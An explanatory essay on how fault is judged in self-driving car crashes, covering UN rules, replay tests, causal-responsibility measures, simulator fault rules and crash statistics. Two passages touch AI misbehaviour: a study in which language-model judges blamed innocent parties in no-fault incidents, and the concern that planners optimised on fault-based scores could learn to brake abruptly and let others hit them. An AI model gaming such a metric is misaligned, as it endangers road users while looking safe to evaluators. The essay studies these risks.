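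The regulation also leaves a gap, because it forbids only collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. If a machine crashes during a very rare event, it has not broken this requirement, even if most careful drivers would have avoided the collision. That may be acceptable for approving a vehicle, since engineers cannot test everything. It is harder to defend as a way to judge a crash, because the person who was hit is unlikely to care how rare the event was.

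### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation 185 and a matching global technical regulation, which belong to two separate treaties. The draft of Regulation 185, quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), requires "as a general concept" that the system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft global technical regulation sets the same level and adds that the system must be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

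Neither instrument appears to prescribe a specific driver model. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must demonstrate this level of safety in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and that the rules do not set fixed test procedures. Proposed guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply this idea, and may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both, with no approach presumed better than another. The guidance was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules.

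This flexibility has a practical justification, because Regulation 157 covers a few motorway situations, while a robotaxi also has to deal with cyclists, roundabouts and people directing traffic by hand. No existing driver model covers all of that. But the flexibility leaves investigators without a set driver model to compare the system against. In crashes where the car ahead braked, a manufacturer that chose the attentive-driver model would find far more of its crashes unpreventable than one that chose the Fuzzy Safety Model. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, wanted regulators to judge the system as a driver and hold it to "demonstrable, enforceable standards".

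A required level of safety also does not settle whether the machine must match the human in every encounter or only on average. In the 2023 study, the simulated driver crashed in about 1 in 500 cut-ins. A system that crashed in 1 in 1,000 would be safer overall but might still crash in some cut-ins that the human would have handled easily. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the authorities and the public would accept this. For approving a fleet, the average may well be the better measure, because waiting for a system that is never worse than a human could delay one that saves lives. But someone hit in an easily avoidable cut-in can still say that a careful driver would have avoided it, and the substitution test supports that claim whatever the system's average.

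### When does the careful driver take over?

The reference driver starts with the speed and position the machine had when the replay begins. Suppose an automated car passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, and a child runs out 15 metres ahead. If the reference driver takes over when the child appears, responds after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car has hardly begun to slow down when it hits the child, so the collision counts as unpreventable under the test. Yet a careful driver might have been passing the vans at 30 km/h, and could then have stopped in about 14 metres.

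The test has cleared the machine even though it left out the machine's worst decision, its speed. In the Pennsylvania case of the pedestrian hidden by a waiting car, a replay that began when the pedestrian came into view could show only whether the motorist reacted quickly enough, not whether he should already have slowed down.

Starting the replay earlier does not fully solve the problem. If the careful driver takes control 100 metres before the vans and slows to 30 km/h at once, the car arrives almost 5 seconds later than the machine did. By then the child in the recording has crossed the road, so the replay shows no collision. But a driver who went past at 80 km/h would also have avoided the child, by arriving sooner, so passing the test does not show that a driver was careful.

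A better replay would keep the distance at which the child appears and change only the speed. The investigator would ask how fast a careful driver would have been going at that point, and whether that driver could have stopped. This requires a model of how careful people choose their speed near parked vehicles, as well as how they brake. The emergency-braking models in Regulation 157 do not cover speed choice, so the investigator would need another source for the speed, such as the RSS rule on limited visibility.

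The starting distance to the car ahead raises a similar difficulty. Some of the simulated drivers in the motorway study started only 0.2 seconds behind another car, which no careful driver would choose. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model still avoided nearly all the crashes when that car braked, presumably because they began to widen the gap at once. If that car had braked sooner, the two models would have had less time to widen the gap and might have crashed more often, in which case more machines would have been excused.

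The starting point also matters in the Zoox crashes. If the reference driver takes over once the vehicle is braking hard and a motorcyclist is close behind, the driver may be unable to prevent the crash. If the driver takes over just before the braking and the road ahead is clear, the driver keeps going and no crash happens. By the second replay, the Zoox vehicle is at fault, which fits NHTSA's conclusion better than the RSS verdict does. A replay should therefore begin before the machine's first questionable decision. An investigator may have to identify that decision by other means, such as a speed limit or a clear-distance rule.

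### When the machine could have done better than a human

Automated cars can react faster than people, but a human benchmark neither gives them credit for this nor requires it. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a stationary car comes into view 20 metres ahead. A human driver with a response time of one second cannot stop in time, but an automated car with a response time of 0.2 seconds can stop in just under 19 metres. If a software error delays the automated car's braking by a second and it crashes, it is not at fault under the substitution test, even though the error caused the collision, because the human would have crashed too.

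For this reason, some respondents to a British government consultation thought that a careful and competent human driver was too low a standard. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had a higher standard that was defined or measurable. It added that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

A higher standard that is fairly easy to define for a single crash is the machine's own specification. An investigator can run the replay again with the machine's software and hardware working as the manufacturer specified. If the machine then avoids the crash, something went wrong with it in the original collision, even if no human could have done better. But a manufacturer could protect itself by specifying a slow response. Regulation 157's braking rule prevents this by setting the same figures for every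 manufacturer, including a response time of 0.35 seconds, shorter than those of the human models. A combined criterion could find the machine at fault if it did worse than either the careful human or a fixed standard for machines.

### A human that no driver can match

A reference driver can also be better than any real person. The table compares a car's stopping distance from 50 km/h under different assumptions. The last row uses the response time that the motorist in the Pennsylvania case claimed for an alert driver.

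| Assumed driver | Delay before the brakes act (seconds) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157's braking rule | 0.35 | 6 | 21 |
| Attentive driver | 0.6 | builds up to 7.59 | 25 |
| Simulated driver from the 2023 study, on average | 0.92 | 6 | 29 |
| Alert driver, as the motorist claimed | 1.5 | 6 | 37 |

If an obstacle appears 27 metres ahead, the attentive driver stops in time, but the average driver from the 2023 study does not. Both sets of researchers meant to describe a skilled driver who was paying attention. The attentive-driver model is based on trained drivers in braking experiments, who may have been readier to brake than someone an hour into a motorway journey.

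Checking such a model against real crashes is difficult. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that a fair comparison would use only crashes in which the driver was skilled and attentive. Investigators often cannot tell how attentive a driver was, particularly if the driver died. When attentive drivers avoid a collision, there may be no crash report, so crash data alone would make them look worse than they are.

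Waymo's reference driver is also ideal in that it is always attentive. Many people can watch the road closely for a minute, but nobody does so on every journey for years. The Department for Transport mentions an operator, apparently Waymo, that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired. The department says only that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

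It is fair to expect a machine to be more attentive than people, because a machine does not get bored. But if it fails that stricter standard, an investigator should report that it missed an engineering target, and should not treat the failure as proof that an ordinary careful driver would have avoided the crash. This distinction matters when a human driver was involved in the same collision, because judging the machine by a response time of 0.6 seconds and the human by 1.5 seconds could put all the fault on the machine, even if both responded after one second.

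## How much did each party contribute?

The replay test gives a yes-or-no answer, but courts that divide damages need shares, and so do engineers deciding which of several components to fix. Computer scientists have defined shares that a program can calculate. Most of these shares measure only causal responsibility, not whether an action was wrong.

### What would have happened otherwise

The usual starting point is the "but for" test, under which an action caused a collision if the collision would not have happened without it.

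Too many things pass the but-for test. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control together. A detector warns the assistant of obstacles, and the car hits an obstacle only if neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. In their example the driver is distracted, but the detector works and the assistant brakes in time. Suppose instead that the detector fails and the car crashes. The crash then has five but-for causes: the detector's failure, the driver's distraction, the driver's failure to brake, the assistant's failure to brake and the obstacle itself. Changing any one of them would have prevented the crash, and the test provides no way to rank them.

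The but-for test can also identify no cause. Suppose the two cars that met at a blind bend on a single-track road, each able to stop in 30 metres, come into view of each other at 70 metres instead of 40. They can now avoid a crash if both brake, but if only one brakes, the other runs into it. Suppose neither brakes. The crash would still have happened if the first driver alone had braked, so the first driver is not a but-for cause, and neither is the second, for the same reason.

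### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases using a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and an equation for how each one depends on the others. For the single-track road, let $A$ be 1 if the first driver fails to brake, $B$ be 1 if the second driver fails to brake, and $C$ be 1 if the cars collide. Then

$$C=\max(A,B)$$

The equation works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. An investigator can set $A$ to 0 by hand and recalculate $C$, but learns nothing about $A$ by setting $C$ to 0.

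Chockler and Halpern run the but-for test on the actual facts, and then again after changing some of the other facts. Roughly, an action is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some such change. Further conditions make sure that the changes did not produce the outcome themselves. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before any single vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

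On the single-track road, both $A$ and $B$ are 1. Setting $A$ to 0 leaves $C$ at 1, so the crash does not depend on the first driver while $B$ is 1. With $B$ changed to 0, the cars collide exactly when $A$ is 1, so the crash does depend on the first driver. Creating this dependence took one change, so the first driver's degree is 1/2, and by symmetry so is the second driver's.

At an open junction, either car braking may be enough to prevent a crash, which gives the equation $C=\min(A,B)$. If neither driver brakes, the crash depends on each driver's failure to brake without any other changes, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

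| What happened | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track road, neither braked | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Single-track road, only the second driver braked | 1 | 0 |
| Open junction, neither braked | 1 | 1 |

The degrees of responsibility at the junction add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages. The first two rows are odder, because the first driver does exactly the same thing in both but has only half the responsibility if the other driver was careless too.

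These degrees also ignore what the drivers knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given its beliefs. For legal purposes, they suggest using what the agent ought to have known. Suppose the first driver had good reason to think the other car was 90 percent likely to brake. At the junction, the blame for not braking is $0.9\times0+0.1\times1=0.1$. On the single-track road, it is $0.9\times1+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.95$. The blame is much higher on the single-track road because both cars have to stop there. Still, 0.1 seems lenient for a driver who knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

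All these numbers depend on the choice of variables. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both children are causes in a model with variables only for the throws and the bottle. Adding a variable for whose rock hit the bottle reduces Billy's degree of responsibility to 0. An investigator would face the same choice if two cars skidded towards a parked van and one reached it first.

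Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do. But the dependence also gives each side's expert a reason to leave things out of the model. If a model has no variable for worn tyres, worn tyres can't count as a cause in it.

### The driver who braked at a yellow light

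Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a real crash in which the choice of variables matters a great deal. Naumov's uncle had recently bought his first car. As he approached a junction, the light turned yellow, and he braked. A lorry hit him from behind, pushing his car through the junction and breaking his neck, though he recovered.

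Jiang and Naumov assume that the lorry could not have stopped in time, whatever its driver did:

| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Car driver brakes** | collision | collision |
| **Car driver continues** | no collision | no collision |

Jiang and Naumov use a counterfactual definition of responsibility: a party is responsible for a collision if it could have taken some action that would have guaranteed no collision, no matter what anyone else did. The uncle, who was driving the car in front, could have guaranteed this by driving on. The lorry driver behind him had no such action, so the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not, which reverses the usual rule about hitting someone from behind. Jiang and Naumov find this reasonable, pointing out that the uncle was a nuclear physicist and must have known that a lorry has far more inertia than a car.

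As with the replay test, the result depends on the starting point, which here is the moment the light changes. A lorry driver who cannot stop for a yellow light was probably following too closely. Under RSS, this would be so if the gap was shorter than the RSS safe distance. If the table included an earlier choice to hang back, the lorry driver could have guaranteed safety by hanging back and then braking, so both drivers would be responsible. The table also leaves out any traffic crossing the junction, which may make driving on look safer than it was.

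The verdict makes more sense as advice for an automated car. A car with rear sensors could detect that the lorry was too close to stop, and it might do better to drive through on yellow if the junction was clear. That does not excuse the lorry driver for following so closely.

### When nobody is responsible

The same definition can make several parties responsible, or none. At the open junction, each driver could have guaranteed safety by braking, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it undesirable because each party can blame the other.

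On the single-track road, both drivers kept going and crashed. Neither could have guaranteed avoiding the crash, because braking works only if the other driver brakes too. Under a definition that requires such a guarantee, neither driver is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. Chockler and Halpern's method assigns each driver a degree of responsibility of one half on the same facts, so the gap comes from the definition.

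Jiang and Naumov use the example of clemency for a prisoner on death row, which in many US states needs the support of both a board and the governor. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither alone could have guaranteed a different result. This is still true if the board decides first, because the board cannot be sure the governor will agree, and the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal.

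In other cases a fixed order does close the gap. Three dancers, one woman and two men, are disqualified if neither man's costume matches the woman's. Nobody can guarantee a match if they all choose at once, but if the woman chooses last, she can copy one of the men, so a failure is her responsibility alone. Rules about giving way work similarly, because the driver who must wait can see what the others are doing before moving. But Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method exists for checking whether a set of rules leaves any gaps, even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order.

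### How many safe moves were left?

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, argue that such models fit traffic badly. The but-for test depends on what would have happened if somebody had not acted, but a car is always doing something, even if it is standing still. They therefore count how many safe options each party's move left the other party, compared with a default move they call the *move de rigueur*.

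If $n_j(a_i)$ is the number of moves party $j$ can make without a collision when party $i$ makes move $a_i$, and $\mu_i$ is the default move for $i$, the Feasible Action-Space Reduction is

$$\mathrm{FeAR}_{i,j}=\frac{n_j(\mu_i)-n_j(a_i)}{n_j(\mu_i)}$$

The other parties' moves stay the same, and the result is limited to the range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that $i$ left $j$ no safe move. A negative value means that $i$ gave $j$ more room than the default would have. George and colleagues call this courteous, and they call giving less room than the default assertive.

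In one of their examples, two robots are in a lane divided into cells, with one empty cell between them. The left robot has two free cells behind it, and the right robot has at least four on its far side. Each can stay put or move up to four cells in either direction. Both move into the empty cell and collide.

This calculation treats standing still as the default. If the right robot had stayed put, the left one would have had four safe moves: two cells left, one cell left, stay, or one cell right. The right robot's actual move removed the last of these, so its responsibility value is $(4-3)/4=0.25$. If the left robot had stayed put, the right one would have had six safe moves. The left robot's actual move reduced them to five, so its value is $1/6$, or about 0.17. The robots made mirror-image moves, but the right one bears more responsibility because it took a safe move from a robot that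 had fewer to begin with.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure from grids to continuous motion. Each move is a constant acceleration in some direction over a short period, and the method measures the size of the region of accelerations that avoid a collision. If the default is to hold speed and direction, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path scores 0.3 because it removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's safe options. The pedestrian, who slows down to let the robot pass, scores −0.1.

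Speeding up is not always assertive, because a party that accelerates when two paths cross may clear the other's path sooner. In one of the 2025 examples, accelerating scored −0.2 and slowing down scored 0.1.

The group also analyzed a rear-end collision in which the car behind accelerates and the car in front brakes gently. For the crash as it affects the rear car, the rear car's share is 0.8 and the front car's is 0.2. For the crash as it affects the front car, each car's share is 0.5. George and colleagues suggest that such separate figures could help divide the cost of damage to each vehicle.

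The front car's 0.5 is not a good basis for that. A party's share in its own collision is defined as the fraction of its safe options that the others left it, so it measures the party's chance to escape and does not depend on what the party then did. In a companion example, the front car accelerates away and nobody crashes, but its share is still 0.5.

The measure also fails when each of two parties does enough on its own to cause the crash. If two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe move, both score 0, because replacing either one's move with the default would still leave the third agent trapped by the other. George and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases. Other limits they list are that the 2025 version treats vehicles as points that can accelerate in any direction and ignores whatever happened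 before the chosen period.

### The default move carries the norm

A party that makes its default move always scores 0 towards everyone else. Choosing the default therefore amounts to deciding what a party may do without being held responsible. George and colleagues show the effect by recalculating the grid collision with different defaults:

| Default move for both robots | Left robot's score | Right robot's score |
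|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Move one cell right | 0 | 0.40 |
| Move two cells right | −0.25 | 0.50 |

Each robot behaves the same way in every row. If the lane is a place to stand, both robots count as assertive and have similar scores. If it is a one-way lane where robots should keep moving right, the robot on the right is going the wrong way, and the robot on the left counts as courteous because it moves more slowly than expected, even though it is in the collision.

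The yellow light is a starker case. In Jiang and Naumov's table, the uncle's braking leaves the lorry driver no safe move. The uncle's score is 1, the highest possible, if the default at a yellow light is to drive on, and 0 if the default is to stop. The calculation can't determine which default is right, but traffic law might.

George and colleagues acknowledge that standing still is fine in a supermarket aisle but not in a fast lane, and they call the design of acceptable defaults an open challenge. Their only firm requirement is that nobody collides if everyone follows the defaults. They suggest that the defaults could come from a model of how pedestrians avoid each other or from the proper responses in RSS. Using RSS would combine a rule of conduct with a graded score, so a driver who departs from the rule in a way that gives others more room would get credit.

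### Two cars on a snowy junction

The methods described so far assume that a driver who brakes will stop. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for the chance that the driver won't. Two automated cars approach a junction in snow and will crash unless at least one of them stops. The first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

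Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash was with each combination of cars held to what it actually did, while the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- Both cars held to not braking: 1
- Only the first held to it, while the second brakes: 0.6
- Only the second held to it, while the first brakes: 0.2
- Both free to brake: $0.2\times0.6=0.12$

They divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the parties one at a time, notes how much each raises the probability, and averages over every order in which they could be added. The first car raises it from 0.12 to 0.6 if it comes first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it comes second:

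$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.2)=0.64$$

The second car's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.6)=0.24$$

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12, which Mu and Najib assign to nobody, is the chance of a crash even if both had braked. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these shares have a fixed total, so a court could scale them to 73 and 27 percent.

Mu and Najib also add the shares to a logic for systems of several agents, so that software can check, for example, whether a plan keeps an agent's responsibility below a limit. They prove that this check needs at most polynomial memory, which makes it no harder than checking a similar existing logic without responsibility.

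The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. That is fair if the difference is bad luck with the ice, but less fair if the second car had bald tyres. If the second car had no working brakes, its chance of failing to stop would be 1, and the same calculation would give it a share of 0 and the first car 0.8. The lorry at the yellow light escaped responsibility in the same way. A criterion that assigns less responsibility to parties less able to avoid a collision needs another rule for parties who made themselves unable to stop.

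### Learning the shares from drivers

Instead of choosing a norm, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, tried to learn one from recorded driving. They start with a safety margin, the smallest distance two cars would reach over the next second if both held their speed and heading, minus a minimum gap. To stay safe, the cars together must keep this margin from shrinking too fast. For each car $i$ the condition is

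$$c_i\geq\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2\geq 0$$

Here $c_i$ is the effect of the car's own steering and acceleration on the margin, plus half of the two cars' shared slack. If $\gamma_i$ is 0, the cars share the work evenly, and if it is positive, car $i$ has to do more than half. If both cars meet their conditions, the margin never falls below zero.

A neural network learned the values of $\gamma$ from driving in Boston's Seaport district by searching for the largest burdens that the recorded drivers still met. The results mostly match common expectations: a following car has to do more than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction has to keep out of the way of one already crossing.

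Cosner and colleagues then applied the learned values to two crashes. In one, a car rear-ended another at a junction, and the rear car had both the greater burden and the larger violations. In the other, a car turned into a road in front of another already driving along it. At first the turning car had more responsibility, but the burdens evened out as it joined the lane, and the other car kept accelerating. The researchers concluded that the turn was irresponsible but that the car already on the road was "ultimately culpable". They admit that this reading is subjective and one of many possible, and many people would at least want to divide the fault.

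They also tested the values as a safety filter on a simulated car, in 120 ten-second runs. Safety violations occurred in one run (0.83 percent) with the learned values and three runs (2.5 percent) with an even split, too few to prove much.

A norm learned this way describes what drivers do, which may not be what they ought to do. If most drivers in the data followed too closely, the network would have to lower the burden on the car behind to fit their behavior. George and colleagues object that the method contains no philosophical notion of responsibility, and so cannot assign responsibility for past events. The method seems better suited to its other purpose of helping automated cars fit in with human traffic.

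*CARGO*, a method for training groups of simulated cars to merge, also uses shares in this forward-looking way. It infers which cars influence which and gives each car a causal share of the responsibility for preventing danger. *CARGO* (2026) reports that in medium traffic, replacing the inferred influences with a model in which every car influences every other reduced successful merges from 51 to 23 percent and raised crashes from 3 to 16 percent. Knowing which cars affect each other evidently helps them learn to cooperate, but the result is not evidence that the shares would be fair after a crash.

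### Why a causal share is not fault

Du and Chen (2026) describe Audita, a system that examines accidents in factories and warehouses where software directs several machines. For each party, it reports separately on the elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. It assesses causation using Chockler and Halpern's degrees. Audita finds a party culpable only if the party breached a duty and has a degree above 0.

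Du and Chen tested it on CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 constructed incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. In one type, a worker is hit during maintenance because nobody sent the command to halt the machine first. The machine that moved was following orders and breached no duty. The party at fault is the one that should have sent the halt command. In another type, a party breaches a duty by sending a command it should not have sent, but causes nothing because a lockout blocks the command.

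When Du and Chen removed Audita's duty layer and left only the causal degrees, the average error over five types of simulated incident rose from 0 to 0.367. The zero error with the duty layer is limited evidence of accuracy, because they set the correct answers using the same definitions that Audita applies. But the increase shows how much purely causal answers differ from those that take duties into account.

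They also asked language models to judge the incidents. In 300 of them nobody was at fault, but the models named a culprit every time, in all three question formats, even though the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NONE". In the maintenance accidents, they blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 percent of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent party as a candidate. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of it and might do better, but an insurer that wants to use one to read crash reports should first test it on crashes that were nobody's fault.

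A malicious party can also raise an innocent party's causal responsibility by arranging its own behaviour so that harm depends on what the innocent party does. A driver who cuts in and brakes hard to stage a crash for the insurance money does much the same to the car behind. Du and Chen had a malicious party do this in 600 further incidents. The innocent party's degree of causal responsibility rose to 1 every time, although it had fulfilled all its duties. Audita never classed the innocent party as culpable, because it counts a party as culpable only if that party breached a duty.

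This protection depends on the quality of the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, every causal degree stayed the same, but the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. They conclude that anyone reporting a verdict should always state the standard behind it. For Feasible Action-Space Reduction, that would mean publishing the default move along with the score.

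## How do simulators and crash statistics count fault?

Audita requires a list of duties for each incident. Driving simulators run thousands of scenes and need a faster method, so most assign fault based on the two parties' positions and speeds at the moment of contact.

### A rule made of positions and speeds

The most widely copied rule comes from nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, on recorded traffic scenes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, says it penalises a planner only when its car "could be responsible for the collision". A later benchmark, NAVSIM, took over the rule. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, set it out as an ordered procedure. Leaving aside a few changes of their own, the first line that applies gives the verdict:

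1. The automated car is stopped: not at fault.
2. The other party is stopped: at fault.
3. The other party is behind the automated car: not at fault.
4. The front of the automated car touches the other party: at fault.
5. The contact is from the side: at fault only if the automated car is across two lanes or partly off the road.

Sources differ on what the last line covers. In the nuPlan paper, it covers a car that is changing lanes. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), it also covers any car in a junction. Under this second description, a car that crosses on green and is hit in the side by someone running a red light is at fault.

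Dauner and colleagues also explain that the benchmark excuses some collisions because most of the other traffic is a recording and cannot react. If the planner drives more slowly than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and runs into the planner's car. Lines 1 and 3 therefore compensate for a limitation of the simulator and have little to do with who deserves blame, but later benchmarks have kept them even where the simulated traffic does react.

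One of these is BehaviorBench, the May 2026 benchmark presented in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. It puts numbers on the terms:

| Term | Meaning in BehaviorBench |
|---|---|
| Stopped | slower than 0.1 m/s |
| Ahead | within a 60-degree cone in front of the car |
| Behind | within a 30-degree sector at the rear |
| Approaching | the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s |
| Changing lane | overlapping at least two lanes and drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m |

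BehaviorBench differs from nuPlan in two ways. A car hit from behind is at fault if it was changing lanes, and contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is always the car's fault. The second rule conflicts with the first line of the procedure when a cyclist rides into a stationary car, and the paper does not specify which rule applies. The simulated pedestrians and cyclists also replay recorded movements, so one may run into the side of a car that was not in the original recording, and the benchmark counts the collision as the planner's fault.

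In the earlier example, a robotaxi brakes for no reason and is still rolling when a motorcyclist hits it from behind. Both are moving, the motorcyclist is behind, and the robotaxi is in its lane, so the robotaxi is not at fault under either version. The reason for braking is not part of the calculation. If a cyclist had hit it instead, the robotaxi would be at fault under BehaviorBench for the same driving.

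In a second crash, a robotaxi changes lanes just in front of a faster car, which hits it from behind. If the robotaxi is still crossing the line, BehaviorBench counts it as at fault but nuPlan does not, because nuPlan checks for contact from behind before it checks lanes. If the impact comes one second later, when the robotaxi is straight in its new lane, neither counts it as at fault, although it left just as little room. Under RSS, fault would depend on the size of that gap.

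Neither version tests whether the car could have avoided the collision. Dauner and colleagues point out that the recordings contain only what the original car could see, so a vehicle can suddenly appear directly in front of the simulated one. Hitting it counts as the planner's fault. When the researchers replayed the recorded human driving, it scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, although presumably very few of those drivers had really hit anything.

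### What the rule teaches a planner

In BehaviorBench, a single at-fault collision reduces a planner's score for the scene to zero. nuPlan does the same for collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and halves the score for hitting one object such as a traffic cone. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM also applies the fault rule to near misses. It projects the car forward for one second at constant speed and deducts points only if the resulting collision would be the car's fault, so a planner loses no points for nearly being hit from behind.

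Some planners apply the fault rule themselves when choosing a path. The winner of the 2023 nuPlan contest relied on a component that generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds, and scores them in nearly the same way as the benchmark. Suppose this planner approaches a yellow light with a lorry close behind, as in Jiang and Naumov's example. If it brakes and the lorry hits it, the collision does not lower the score for braking.

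Fault rules also shape training. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, trained simulated motorway traffic by letting copies of one driving policy interact, and penalised only the vehicle at fault in each collision. Vehicle $i$ is at fault for hitting vehicle $j$ if

$$(p_j-p_i)^{\top}f_j>\tfrac{1}{2}\ell_j$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions, $f_j$ is the direction in which $j$ is facing, and $\ell_j$ is the length of $j$. The left-hand side measures how far $i$ is behind $j$, so the vehicle behind gets the penalty. If neither is clearly behind, both do. Qiu and colleagues call this important for stable training and good performance, though none of their experiments isolates its effect. A likely reason is that a driver hit from behind learns little from being punished for it. But a driver that brakes for no reason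 escapes punishment too.

A benchmark's score can directly affect how a planner is trained. *CaRL* (2025) describes a second version of its planner whose reward copied the trade-offs in nuPlan's score, with the stated aim of maximising that score.

None of these works documents such a planner learning to brake sharply and let others run into it, though that would be a natural thing for it to learn. The nuPlan paper does acknowledge that its metrics reward conservative driving. *TreeIRL* (2025) counts collisions from behind separately and treats them as a sign that the car was too slow for the traffic. This interpretation is sensible when the traffic is a recording, but it would also hide a planner that braked without cause.

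NAVSIM's newer score applies a limited version of the substitution test: it does not penalize a planner for breaking certain rules, such as leaving the road, if the recorded human driver broke them too. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the score on a planner that drove straight ahead with no information about other road users. In one software setup, the score wrongly ranked that planner above the recorded human driving, 79.6 to 74.0.

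The cause was an unstable speed calculation, which threw the simulated cars kilometres off the road. It also displaced the recorded human, typically by about 7 kilometres. Because the human appeared to have left the road too, the scoring rule excused the planner almost every time. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. The planner had done nothing to exploit the error, but excusing a planner for something a human also did is reliable only if the human's driving is recorded accurately.

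A simple protection against a misleading count is to publish more than one. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports all collisions, at-fault collisions, and how sharply each at-fault collision changed the car's speed. It describes its at-fault filter as removing cases where an "inattentive partner" hit the car from the side, although positions and speeds can't show whether anyone was paying attention.

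### Injury crashes and liability claims

Statistics on real crashes involve the same choice. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This counts every injury crash, including those where someone hit a stationary Waymo. The comparison is direct evidence about whether people get hurt less often, but it cannot show how many of the remaining crashes were Waymo's fault.

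Insurance claims are a closer measure of fault, because liability claimants seek money from whoever they hold responsible. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. They found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Such figures are also useful because the person deciding whether to claim usually has no stake in making the robotaxi look good.

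But claims also depend on the law. Suppose a robotaxi turns left in front of a speeding oncoming car, and a court would put 40 percent of the fault on the robotaxi and 60 percent on the other driver. In most US states that driver would recover nothing, and so has little reason to claim. The robotaxi's 40 percent may then be missing from the statistics, unless a passenger claims. In a state that bars recovery by anyone who was negligent, even a robotaxi with 90 percent of the fault could face no claim from the other driver.

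The two studies cover different periods and different kinds of event, so comparing the 82 percent with the 92 percent does not show that other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, though that may well be true.

### "Blame-free" crashes

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* against judging safety by at-fault crashes alone. He asks readers to imagine a robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than people do. Human drivers keep rear-ending it, and it has twice as many crashes as a human driver, none of them its fault. A count of at-fault crashes would show a perfect record, while its passengers would be twice as likely to get hurt. Zoox's recall shows that unnecessary hard braking does happen.

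The count of at-fault crashes also doesn't measure defensive driving. A car that avoids crashes when other people make mistakes is safer than one that is merely never at fault, but a company that reports only at-fault crashes has less reason to build the safer car.

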